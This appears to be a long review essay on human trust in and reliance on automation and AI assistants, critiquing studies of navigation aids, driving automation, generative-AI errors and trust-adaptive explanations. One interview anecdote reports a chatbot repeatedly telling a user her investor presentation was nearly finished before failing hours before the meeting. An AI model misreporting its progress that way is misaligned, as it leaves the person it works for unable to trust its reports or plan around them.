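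The researchers tested whether transparency, meaning information about how the aid works, would help students use it better. In the first experiment, they told 72 students that the aid took the navigation rules into account. Students followed its correct advice to turn left, against the usual rule, 61% of the time. Pharmer and colleagues compare this with 48% in an earlier experiment without this feature. However, their introduction gives the earlier rate for left turns as 63%, perhaps for a different set of trials, which would mean there was no improvement. The aid's algorithm had also changed between the experiments, so any improvement may not be due to the explanation.

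The second experiment tested a different kind of transparency by showing half of the 56 students the aid's confidence in each recommendation. The table covers the 32 encounters in which the aid recommended a turn, and the last column combines both groups.

| Difficulty | Advice was right | Confidence shown | Students followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 75–80% | 81% |
| Medium | 73% | 70–74% | 73% |
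| Hard | 59% | 65–69% | 64% |

Showing the aid's confidence had no significant effect on trust or compliance. Students who saw the confidence ratings followed 61% of the aid's wrong recommendations and the others followed 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This may be because the ratings were so uninformative. The aid's accuracy differed by 41 percentage points between easy and hard problems, but its stated confidence never differed by more than 15. A student who saw "75%" could not tell that the aid was always right on problems like that one.

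At the end of each experiment, students rated on a ten-point scale how much they had trusted the system to give accurate advice. The correlation between this rating and compliance was 0.45 in the first experiment. In the second, it was 0.59 among students who saw the confidence ratings and 0.67 among those who did not. The last two figures are also imprecise, because with 28 students in each group, their 95% confidence intervals would run from 0.28 to 0.79 and from 0.40 to 0.83. The intervals would be wider if some students gave no trust rating, as the reported statistics suggest.

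### Possible reasons for the gap

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because the aviators' results are compatible with a fairly strong relationship between trust and use. But the studies also differed in several ways that could have produced a real disagreement.

| | Aviators | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Four tasks at once | One ship to steer |
| Trust questions | 12 items after each of four trials | One question about trust, at the end |
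| Measure of use | Time switched on, delegation, accepted prompts | Share of recommendations followed |
| Choice | Could leave the automation off | Saw advice every time, could reject it |

The way students were asked about trust is probably one reason the results differed. They rated their trust after making all their decisions, and the next item on the questionnaire asked whether they had followed the aid's advice. Someone who remembered following it most of the time might have inferred that they trusted it. In Drzakowski's luggage-screening experiment, trust was also more closely related to accepting the detector's mistakes when she measured it at the end. But the aviators also rated their trust after using the automation, so timing cannot be the whole explanation.

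How the studies measured use may matter more. Pharmer and colleagues measured agreement, which also counts turns that students would have made without the aid. A student who is good at the task will often agree with a good aid, and may trust it because it keeps confirming her own judgement. Her trust and compliance will then both be high, even if she never depends on the aid. This can't happen in the same way when researchers measure how long someone leaves automation switched on.

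The aviators also gave a single trust rating per trial for automation that could do four different jobs, while the students rated an aid that did only one. An aviator who trusted the automation with resources but not with communications might give it a middling rating, which would poorly predict whether the aviator would use it for either job.

High workload could also weaken the connection between trust and use, if busy people switch automation on because they need help, whether or not they trust it. Patton's ship-tracking experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because trust was more closely related to use with 28 ships than with two.

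Freedom of choice probably doesn't explain the difference. The aviators had at least as much freedom as the students, so on Hoff and Bashir's account their trust should have predicted their use better, not worse.

Researchers could test these explanations without building a new simulator. They could ask aviators to rate the automation separately for each task. They could also ask students halfway through how much they trust the aid, then see whether that trust predicts how often they change their answers to match the aid's in the second half.

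### Dependence that changes while trust stays level

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, tracked how trust in an aid and dependence on it changed over 300 trials as the aid got better or worse. Participants decided whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, saw the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in six blocks of trials for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

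The researchers recruited 139 people online and analysed data from the 80 whose unaided answers were accurate enough to suggest that they were paying attention. They measured dependence by how often people switched answers when the aid disagreed with their first answer. Participants also rated their trust every ten trials.

Trust did not change significantly in either group. Dependence changed differently in the two groups (p < 0.001), rising by about 2 percentage points per block in the group whose aid improved and falling by about 3 in the group whose aid got worse. Neither trend was significant by itself. Over the whole experiment, the aid's reliability changed by 50 percentage points and dependence by only about 10 to 15.

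Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. This is the reverse of the pattern Patton and Wickens found across studies, in which reliability affected trust more than dependence.

The change in switching may have a simpler explanation. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time without help. When she and the aid disagree, she changes her answer 50% of the time if it was wrong but only 30% of the time if it was right, because she tends to be surer of her correct answers. If the aid is right half the time, and its errors are unrelated to hers, her first answer is correct in 70% of their disagreements, so she switches 36% of the time. If the aid is always right, they disagree only when she is wrong, so she switches 50% of the time. Her measured dependence is 14 points higher with the perfect aid, about the same increase as in the experiment, even though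 she treats both aids the same way.

This explanation requires people to have some sense of when they are wrong, which Holland and colleagues doubt. The researchers could test it by calculating the switching rate separately for correct and incorrect first answers. If both rates rose as the aid improved, participants really were depending on it more.

Participants apparently received no feedback on their answers, so they could judge the aid only by how often it agreed with them. They had much less information than people in Yang and colleagues' memory test, which makes their steady trust ratings less surprising.

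### Driving in heavy rain

People notice a car's mistakes more easily than an aid's wrong guess about coloured squares. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 drivers in a simulator with automation that steered and maintained speed while the drivers watched YouTube videos. The drivers remained responsible for safety and could take over at any time. They rated their trust aloud, from 1 to 7, eight times during each drive, which lasted about 15 minutes.

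The first drive was in sunshine with highly reliable automation. The second was in heavy rain with poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly toward the lane marking four times. The researchers also told drivers that half their payment depended on how well they drove, although everyone received the full amount.

| | Low risk | High risk | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1–7) | 5.72 | 3.77 | 1.8 |
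| Times the driver took over | 1.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Share of gaze on the video | 42% | 27% | 0.7 |

Trust and both kinds of behaviour changed in the expected direction, and trust changed the most. This agrees better with Patton and Wickens than the colour experiment does. Ebinger and colleagues compared averages for the two drives, so their result doesn't show whether the drivers who lost the most trust also took over most often.

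The study also doesn't isolate the effect of risk. A car that swerves gives its driver reason to doubt the automation as well as to worry about the road. The car swerved four times and drivers made only two additional takeovers on average, so they could simply have been grabbing the wheel when the car moved. All participants also did the low-risk drive first. The researchers argue that this should have worked against their result, since people usually come to trust automation more as they use it.

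In the third drive, the car swerved strongly into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. The swerves came early in the drive for half the drivers and late for the other half. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant. With 20 drivers in each group, the true difference could be as large as 19 percentage points in one direction or 12 in the other.

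Guo and Yang's model predicts a larger loss of trust after an early failure, but even the "early" group had driven for about half an hour before the failure. The researchers told participants that each drive used a different version of the automation, but drivers may still have carried over some of what they learned.

Drivers also varied widely around these averages. The standard deviation of the loss in trust was 27 percentage points in the early group and 20 in the late group, so some drivers must have lost much more than a third of their trust, and others very little, after the same swerve.

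Ebinger and colleagues followed recovery in the early group. Trust began to rise within ten seconds of the second failure and eventually returned to its earlier level. Drivers looked at the road more after the failures but soon went back to their videos, and the researchers found no sign that this took longer than the initial increase in attention. Measuring only where drivers looked might have suggested that they regained their trust sooner than they did.

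### Equal trust in aids that make different errors

Two aids can be equally reliable and still make different kinds of error. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), 68 people monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Slides by co-author Yamani, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025), list four versions of the aid. One was always right, and the other three were right 70% of the time. Of those three, one's errors were mostly false alarms and another's were mostly missed dangers.

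False alarms may be easier to notice than misses, so Jackson and colleagues made the two equally noticeable. Both types of error reduced trust by similar amounts, but participants complied more with alerts from the aid that tended to miss dangers, and relied more on silence from the aid that tended to give false alarms.

This is sensible even for someone who trusts both aids equally. Two aids might each monitor 100 encounters, half of them dangerous, and get 30 wrong. If the first aid's errors are all misses, it raises 20 alerts, all correct, and stays silent 80 times, 30 of them wrongly. If the second aid's errors are all false alarms, it raises 80 alerts, 30 of them false, and is always right when silent.

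The pattern is clearer than in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, where false alarms made students ignore accurate green lights too. In Yamani's summary, each kind of error had its larger effect on the response it logically concerns, but it may also have had a smaller effect on the other.

Yamani's notes also report that trust mediated the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance. Trust may help explain why people comply less with a faulty aid than with a perfect one. But it cannot explain why they comply less with an aid that gives false alarms than with one that misses dangers, because participants trusted the two about equally.

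In his master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) had participants monitor two drones at once. When one drone was unreliable, participants trusted and used the other less, even though it worked perfectly. By contrast, Lee and See reported in their review that operators lost trust in a faulty controller but not in similar controllers that worked independently. Jackson's participants may have seen the two drones as parts of one system, and a fault in one as a sign that something was wrong with both. The aviators delegated resource management more than twice as often as communications, so they clearly distinguished between the jobs their automation could do. But they gave only one trust rating per trial, so we can't tell whether they also trusted the automation more with one job than with the other.

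## Errors by generative AI: who uses it less afterwards

The aviators handed some jobs to the automation much more readily than others. Users of generative AI have to make many more such choices, because one system can do thousands of jobs and does some of them surprisingly badly. It may summarise a long report well and then miscount the letters in a word. Researchers call these uneven abilities a "jagged frontier". Someone who sees such a system fail at one task has to judge whether it is likely to fail at others.

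*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this decision with 577 US adults recruited online. The researchers preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses before collecting data.

### Bidding for a turn with the AI

Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. For each diagram, they saw a sketch and a text prompt, and earned 10 cents if they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed. The tool failed once, three times or five times, depending on the group. In half the groups it failed on the simplest diagrams, such as a chain of three boxes, and in the other half it failed on the most complex, such as seven boxes with a fork.

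Participants then saw eight new diagrams and could earn 50 cents for each one the tool produced from a prompt they wrote. They had to buy each turn with the tool. They entered the most they would pay, and the computer drew a random price. If their bid was at least as high as the price, they paid the price and used the tool. Otherwise they kept their money and got no turn. They did not see the results of their prompts until the end, so the results could not affect later bids.

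This procedure, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, rewards honest bids because a bid determines whether people pay but not how much. Suppose a participant thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success, which makes a turn worth 30 cents on average. If she bids 20 cents and the price is 25, she misses a good deal. If she bids 40 and the price is 35, she pays more than the turn is worth. Unless she minds small risks, she should bid 30 cents.

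Participants could not earn the reward by drawing the diagram themselves, so confidence in their own drawing could hardly affect their bids, although confidence in their prompts could. Bids therefore measure dependence in a way that closely follows what people believe about the tool.

The table shows the average bids and the four hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| More errors lower bids | 27 cents after one error, 24 after three, 21 after five | Yes |
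| Errors on easy tasks lower bids more than errors on hard tasks | 23 cents after easy-task errors, 25 after hard-task errors (p = 0.16) | No |
| Difficulty matters more after several errors than after one | Gap of 1 cent after several errors, 2 cents after one | No |
| Errors on easy tasks lower bids at least as much as two additional errors on hard tasks | Held for three easy errors against five hard ones, but not for one against three | Partly |

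Errors reduced bids, but not by much. If participants bid what they thought a turn was worth, their bids imply that they expected success 54%, 48% and 42% of the time after seeing the tool succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, respectively. They may have expected their own prompts to work less well than those in the demonstration. But if they had expected their prompts to succeed 60% as often, their bids would have been 27, 21 and 15 cents, a drop twice as large as the actual one.

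Participants' earlier opinions of AI may explain the small reaction. In Guo and Yang's model, with successes and failures weighted equally, the bids fit people who began as if they had already seen 23 attempts, nine of them successful. Ten demonstrations would change such people's expectations only moderately. Other explanations are possible, such as a habit of bidding near the middle of the range.

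### Why an easy task might matter more

People have reasons to take a failure on an easy task more seriously. They know the right answer, so they notice the failure more easily, and they may assume that a tool that fails at something simple will also fail at something difficult. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this idea in 2006 with an aid for detecting targets. In one experiment, the aid missed targets only on easy trials for some participants and only on difficult trials for others. Those who saw it fail on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and performed worse overall. A second experiment found similar effects for misses and false alarms.

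Their participants gave up help where they probably needed it most. Pharmer and colleagues describe the opposite danger, in which people follow an aid on a hard task when they would do better alone. Wickens and Dixon compared such an aid to a "concrete life preserver".

In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, the difficulty of the tasks the AI got wrong did not significantly affect bids for it. They had expected errors on easy tasks to make the AI seem less predictable, and so less worth paying for. They cite two studies in which people judged a system to be less accurate after it made errors on tasks labelled "easy".

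The difference of 1 to 2 cents has a margin of error of about 2 to 3 cents, so making errors on easy tasks rather than hard ones could plausibly reduce bids as much as two additional errors did. The partial support for the fourth hypothesis does not help settle this, because the hypothesis could pass its test even if difficulty made no difference. The researchers counted it as supported if bids after easy errors were less than 5 cents higher than bids after two more hard errors, and two more errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents.

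Average bids could also hide what participants learned. Someone who sees the tool fail on simple diagrams might bid 10 cents for simple ones and 40 for complex ones, while someone who sees it fail on complex diagrams might bid 40 cents for simple ones and 10 for complex ones. Over an equal number of each, both would average 25 cents despite having drawn opposite conclusions about when to use the tool.

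The researchers suggest that people's use of a tool depends on how clearly they can see where it fails. A calculator is very unlike a human, but people use it without hesitation because they know what it can do. In the experiment, the tasks appeared roughly in order of difficulty and all the errors were at one end, so both patterns were easy to learn. The researchers propose repeating the experiment with errors that follow a less obvious pattern, or none. The participants in the 2006 study had also done the task themselves, so an error on an easy trial showed them that they could sometimes do better than the aid. People who only watched a tool draw diagrams couldn't make that comparison.

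Difficulty did seem to affect attitudes. Participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the tasks, and their ratings changed differently depending on whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks (p = 0.036). The researchers take this as evidence that difficulty affects beliefs about AI, but their test was one-sided, meaning it looked for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07, so the evidence is weak.

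### Who bid less

Reactions differed most clearly by how often people read or watched anything about AI. Among those who rarely or never did, five errors on easy tasks led to significantly lower bids than five errors on hard tasks. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. After five errors on easy tasks, the first group bid 9 cents less than the second, a gap larger than the average effect of going from one error to five.

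This makes sense if people who know little about AI expect it to struggle with the same things a person would. Someone who has read about chatbots failing at simple puzzles will be less surprised by a botched three-box diagram. But the finding comes from an exploratory analysis with 63 comparisons. Although the researchers corrected for that number, their standard errors look too small. A comparison within one of the six groups is reportedly about as precise as one between the two halves of the whole sample, even though it involves fewer people. That could happen if the analysis treated each person's eight bids as coming from different people, in which case the evidence is weaker than it appears.

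Anthis and colleagues also asked participants what they expected from AI before showing them any errors, and used the answers to adjust the comparison between groups. They have published their data, so other researchers could directly test how earlier attitudes affect use after an error by checking whether people with high expectations lowered their bids more than people with low ones.

### Daily users who carry on

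Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, found people who kept using chatbots after much more serious failures. They studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. The main participants, who all used a chatbot every day, recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, then gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. In each city, four of these participants did another interview with a friend or relative present, and four did a follow-up interview online.

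A business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot afterwards. She felt that AI had helped her in much more important ways, including in leaving a religious cult.

Sal, a medical student, got investment advice from a generative AI system that was based on an invented figure, and he noticed the error only after a long exchange. He was no more cautious afterwards, explaining, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." By his own account, he depended on the system without trusting it.

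Beacock and colleagues conclude that people weigh errors against a feeling that AI increases what they can do, and that this feeling often matters more than accuracy. Their claim that existing theories of trust cannot explain this behaviour goes too far, since Lee and See already held that trust is only one influence on reliance. Using an unreliable tool can also be sensible. A chatbot that saves half an hour on each of nine tasks and wastes two hours on the tenth still saves two and a half hours overall.

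The interviews also show different forms of continued use. Teddy, a salesman, switched to another chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck, but used AI as much as before. Lila repeatedly redrafted work emails with a chatbot, then blamed herself for the wasted time. She had always doubted her ability and assumed that the chatbot wrote better than she did. People who blame themselves this way have little reason to think worse of the system.

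Interviews are good for finding explanations like these, which a researcher might not think to include in a questionnaire. They cannot show that feeling more capable caused people to keep using AI. People who use a chatbot every day may look for benefits to justify the habit, or notice more benefits because they use it more. Isaac, a young man in the semiconductor industry, used AI often but did not feel that it increased his control over his life, so people can keep using it without that feeling. The researchers say their data cannot establish independent causes.

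The choice of participants is a more serious limitation. If 100 people experience a bad error and 40 of them stop using AI, a study of daily users can recruit only from the other 60, all of whom will say that the error did not make them stop. The researchers deliberately chose people who had made AI part of their lives, so their findings describe people who kept using it but cannot show how many stopped. The study was also a Google project, and Google sells one of the chatbots that participants used. A better study would follow new users for several months, ask about benefits before the first serious error, and compare their answers with records of use.

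The interviews and the bidding experiment are compatible even if errors make everyone value AI less. If the prices in the experiment were spread evenly from 0 to 50 cents, a person who lowered her bid from 27 to 21 cents would buy 42% of turns instead of 54%. At a fixed price of 5 cents, she would still buy every turn. Asking a chatbot a question usually takes only a few seconds, so an error can make its answers worth less to someone without changing how often they ask. They may instead change how carefully they check the answers or which questions they ask.

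### Errors without feedback

Rhonda and Sal eventually found out that the AI had failed them, and participants in the diagram experiment saw every error. In ordinary use, people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, which makes its errors harder to notice.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much feedback matters. In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with the AI model GPT-4.5, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the model was always right for one group, right half the time for another and always wrong for a third. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model always disagreed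 with the student.

| First four conversations | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who adopted its answer in the fifth | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Would follow its advice in real life (1–7) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| How often it was wrong, according to students (1–7) | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Students who had seen the model argue for four wrong answers knew it was unreliable, yet most still changed their answer to match the model's. Each question had only two options, so an adviser that was always wrong should have made them more confident whenever it disagreed with them. However, the researchers chose a fifth question that each student felt very unsure about, and estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The students also rated the model after learning the answer to the fifth question, so some may have had a higher opinion of it when they followed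 it than when they rated it.

Jones and colleagues report that, across the experiments, people who received feedback followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Those who received none followed helpful assistants 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%, and the researchers conclude that a helpful record gave an assistant no advantage without feedback.

People who scored high on need for cognition, a tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, were best at resisting the assistants' arguments. This may help explain why some people over-rely on assistants more than others, but the researchers measured need for cognition at the end of the study.

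### Trust before and after wrong advice

In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025), fifty students of computing-related subjects first answered questions about their trust in AI, their worries about it, their knowledge of AI and programming, their confidence as programmers and their need for cognition. They then solved 14 Python problems with a chatbot that gave correct advice on eight and deliberately wrong advice on six. Afterwards, they rated how much they trusted this chatbot.

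None of the attitudes or abilities measured beforehand was significantly related to over-reliance. Trust measured afterwards was, with a correlation of 0.44.

The second figure does not show that trust caused students to accept wrong advice, because the advice came before the rating. If students rated the chatbot purely on what they noticed, a hypothetical student who spotted all six errors would conclude that it was right in 8 of 14 cases, or 57%. Another who spotted only one would conclude that it was right in 13 of 14, or 93%, and would trust it more because she had missed the other errors. Drzakowski's luggage-screening experiment had a similar pattern.

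Pitts and colleagues propose a "false-confidence loop", in which students who accept a suggestion trust the chatbot more and then check the next suggestion less. But accepting suggestions could raise trust, and so produce the correlation, even if trust doesn't reduce checking. If the whole loop operates, students should accept more wrong advice late in the session than early. The problems came in random order, so researchers could test this with the existing data. Trust ratings during the task would also help. *Adjust for Trust*, a 2025 work on assistants that adapt to a user's trust, assumes that the assistant gets such a rating after every interaction.

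The study may also have missed a relationship with earlier attitudes. With 50 students, a correlation has to exceed about 0.28 to be significant, so a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than 40% of the time. Six wrong recommendations per student give only a rough measure of over-reliance. Pitts and colleagues call their work a pilot study.

Programming knowledge was more clearly related to under-reliance. Students who knew more rejected less of the correct advice (a correlation of −0.44), as did those with more confidence in their programming (−0.31) and those with a higher need for cognition (−0.31). Knowledge may therefore have helped students mainly by letting them recognise good advice. General trust in AI was not significantly related to under-reliance.

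### How people interpret different mistakes

People who notice the same mistake can disagree about how bad it is. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people recruited online three invented conversations between a chatbot and a user named Alice. In one, the chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking because it mixed up time zones. In another, it cited an article that did not exist. In the third, it suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who wanted to be an engineer. She asked whether it would have said the same to a boy. Each time, the chatbot apologised and corrected itself.

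Participants rated how angry they would be and whether they would stop using the chatbot. They also explained their reactions, which the researchers sorted into categories.

| | Wrong booking time | Invented article | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger and intention to stop using it (average, 1–7) | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Called it a serious error | 9% | 8% | 19% |
| Expressed distrust | 9% | 18% | 15% |

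Average anger and intention to stop using the chatbot did not differ significantly between the three mistakes. But participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong booking time than after the other two mistakes. People can easily see a time-zone error as a single slip, whereas an invented article gives them reason to doubt every other reference. About 12% of the explanations for the booking error blamed the user, for example for giving unclear information, compared with only 4% for the invented article.

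The biased career advice divided people most clearly. Participants called it minor in 40% of the explanations, and one participant thought Alice was too sensitive. Another saw blatant sexism and said they would be much less likely to use or trust the chatbot. These two disagree about whether the chatbot made a real error, so they could react differently even if they had the same expectations of AI and the same tendency toward all-or-none thinking.

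Anger also poorly predicts whether someone will stop using a chatbot. One participant said they would not be angry about the invented article, but probably wouldn't use the chatbot again because they would expect another mistake. The researchers' scale averages anger with the intention to stop, so it would give this participant a middling score. All the reactions were also to imagined situations. Rhonda was frustrated enough to tell her chatbot that she could not deal with it, but she still went back to it.

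Participants generally preferred apologies that explained the cause of a mistake over a simple "I'm sorry". For the biased advice, however, they preferred an apology that acknowledged the harm. The explanatory apology attributed the bias to stereotypes in the chatbot's training data, which some participants saw as an excuse.

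## Changing what an AI assistant shows when trust is too high or too low

A chatbot's apology comes after an error has already changed what the user thinks of it. *Adjust for Trust* describes assistants that act earlier, changing what they show before a person's next decision when that person's trust is very high or very low. This can help only if trust at that moment is related to what the person does next, so the researchers tested for that relationship first.

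### Trust just before a decision

Sixty laypeople with university degrees answered two-choice school science questions, and 20 doctors chose one of four possible diagnoses for each patient described. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw a simulated assistant's answer and stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The assistant was right 71% of the time, but half the laypeople used an overconfident version that was right 64% of the time. Without help, laypeople were right 67% of the time and doctors 74%.

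The researchers analysed the problems on which the assistant disagreed with a person's first answer. The more people trusted the assistant after one problem, the more often they switched to its answer on the next. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

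The correlations between trust and switching, from 0.80 to 0.95, are compatible with the average of 0.15 in Patton's review. The higher correlations compare each possible trust rating with the average switching rate at that rating, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 20% at a trust of 0 to 70% at a trust of 10. The correlation between the ratings and the average switching rates is then 1. But if people's ratings average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, the correlation between a person's rating and a single decision is 0.2.

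A rating taken just before a decision will probably still predict it better than a general attitude measured once. A doctor's attitude to machines covers cash machines as well as diagnostic software, and it may hardly change when the software is wrong three times in a row. Her latest rating is about that software and can reflect those errors. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a review of 96 studies by Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), cites an experiment in which ratings at each moment captured trust better than a single rating at the end. The doctor's rating also comes before her decision, unlike the rating in the programming study by Pitts and colleagues.

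However, the analysis pooled everyone's decisions. If one doctor always rates her trust at 9 and often switches, while another always rates his at 3 and rarely does, the same pattern appears although neither doctor's trust changes. A single early rating would then predict their behaviour just as well. Comparing each person's high-trust decisions with their own low-trust decisions would show whether the timing matters.

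### Explanations for and against the assistant's answer

The researchers used these results to choose two trust thresholds. When trust was below 5, they tried to make people take the assistant's advice more seriously, and when it was above 8, they tried to make people more critical of the advice. They recruited 30 laypeople or 20 doctors for each condition in the main experiments.

When people's trust was low, the assistant showed them a supporting explanation, three or four sentences on why its answer was right, and made them wait 15 seconds before deciding. When trust was high, it showed them a counter-explanation with one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. The AI model GPT-4o wrote both kinds of explanation in advance. In another experiment, which used only science questions, the assistant only slowed people down. The table compares each change with an assistant that always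 behaved the same way, and the ranges cover the different tasks.

| Change | Shown when trust was | Effect on reliance | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | Below 5 | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Rose by 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation | Above 8 | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% | Rose by 8–20% |
| "AI is thinking" message for 10 seconds | Below 5 | Little or no improvement | No improvement |
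| 10-second pause before the final answer | Above 8 | Over-reliance fell | Rose |

Explanations worked less well when everyone always saw them. Always showing supporting explanations made doctors less accurate overall, and always showing counter-explanations made high-trust users of the overconfident assistant do worse than people who saw none. The researchers suspect that people stop believing explanations after repeatedly seeing them for wrong answers, and read counter-explanations less carefully when they always appear.

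Combining the two kinds of explanation gave the best results on both tasks. The researchers then tested the combination again with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group.

| | Same display for everyone | Display adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when trust was below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Under-reliance when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
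| Over-reliance plus under-reliance, at either extreme | 83.5% | 68.2% |

The last row shows that people became better at telling good advice from bad, beyond any general change in their willingness to accept advice. Someone who accepts 90% of all recommendations, whether right or wrong, has an over-reliance rate of 90% and an under-reliance rate of 10%. Someone who accepts only 20% has rates of 20% and 80%. Both pairs add up to 100%. The sum is below 100% only if people accept correct advice more often than wrong advice. In this experiment, the gap between those two acceptance rates grew from about 17 to 32 percentage points.

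These comparisons have a weakness, because the explanations can change who has low trust. If they quickly raise the trust of people who are easy to persuade, the remaining low-trust decisions come from a different mix of people than in the control group. Counting all disagreements, regardless of trust, avoids this problem. The adaptive explanations still did better by that measure in almost every case, but the researchers did not test those differences for significance. The evidence about individuals is also limited, because when the researchers averaged the results by person, most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough decisions at extreme levels of trust.

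### An estimate, a threshold and a response

Outside an experiment, an assistant that adjusts what it shows based on trust needs an estimate of the person's trust, thresholds for too high and too low, and a useful response in each case.

An assistant can estimate people's trust by asking them to rate their trust after every decision. Asking did not seem to change how people used the assistant, since over-reliance was similar in the groups that did and did not rate their trust (35% and 37%). But few people would put up with being asked after every chatbot answer, so the researchers tried to infer trust from events such as the assistant's recent errors. The best of their five methods correlated with people's ratings at 0.51.

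None of the methods was good at identifying when to intervene. The best had F1 scores of about 0.5. F1 combines the share of flagged moments that are real with the share of real moments that get flagged, so a method with that score might flag half of the high-trust moments and be wrong in half of its flags. Personality questionnaires are unlikely to solve this problem, because they predicted people's trust patterns poorly in the drone task.

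Such estimates might still be good enough for some purposes. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a robot inferred its partner's trust from their interactions and took it into account when making decisions. This improved the team's performance.

The thresholds of 5 and 8 are also crude because they ignore how good the assistant is. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the assistant's actual trustworthiness.

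Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that makes this comparison. It estimates the user's trust and its own trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts the second from the first. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and a user's trust is 0.85. If the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness is 0.60, the gap of 0.25 counts as overtrust. If its estimated trustworthiness is 0.80, the gap is 0.05 and the same user counts as well calibrated.

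The second estimate was hard to get right. In 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, a human observer had to judge how seriously each event affected the chatbot's trustworthiness. The estimate also started from a general benchmark, which may have little to do with the specific task. The thresholds were supposed to make the chatbot step in sooner when more was at stake, but they did not.

Ding and colleagues programmed the chatbot to respond to overtrust with explanations. This was also questionable, because the gap narrowed in all six cases where it gave a correction instead. Six cases are very few, though, and the researchers designed the sessions to find faults in the system, not to measure what causes trust to change.

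### When the rating and the behaviour disagree

A trust rating can trigger the wrong response from an assistant even when the user answers honestly. Here are two hypothetical users of an assistant that uses the thresholds from *Adjust for Trust*.

| | Careful user | Reluctant follower |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 9 | 3 |
| Behaviour | Checks every answer | Accepts answers without checking |
| What the assistant shows | Reasons why its answer may be wrong | Reasons why its answer is right |
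| Likely result | Lost time, and doubts about some correct answers | Even less reason to question wrong answers |

The careful user mostly loses time, but the reluctant follower gets the opposite of the help she needs. She may resemble Sal, the medical student who depended on AI without trusting it. More trust wouldn't fix over-reliance that comes from a mistake or a wish to avoid responsibility for a decision, two other possible causes noted in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking.

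Careful users may be common. High-trust doctors accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own first answer and rejected the other 74% without a counter-explanation, so most warnings about those diagnoses would have been unnecessary. Warnings can still be worthwhile if they burden users little and prevent some serious errors, but a high trust rating alone is a poor sign that a user is about to make an error.

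Watching behaviour would help with the reluctant follower. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which people saw a cue when they relied on a system while it was inaccurate, or ignored it while it was accurate. They did better than people who saw information about the system's performance all the time. This method doesn't require a trust rating, but the system has to detect when it is likely to be wrong.

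Behaviour can also be a misleading measure of trust if a system records only whether people accept its answers. In the chatbot that Ding and colleagues built, about 85% of the trust estimate comes from whether users accept or reject answers, and the rest comes from their ratings. The chatbot would probably classify the reluctant follower correctly, as someone who depends on it heavily. But it could misclassify the careful user as someone who trusts it blindly, unless it also recorded whether people open its sources or search for the answer elsewhere.

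### Showing everyone how sure the assistant is

Most of the interventions that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, in studies from 1992 to 2023, give all users the same information. Confidence displays and updates on reliability often helped people adjust their trust, but sometimes added to their workload. Explanations helped in some experiments and had no effect in others. The reviewers also point out that the most common test shows only whether people are sensitive to differences in reliability, not whether their trust is at the right level.

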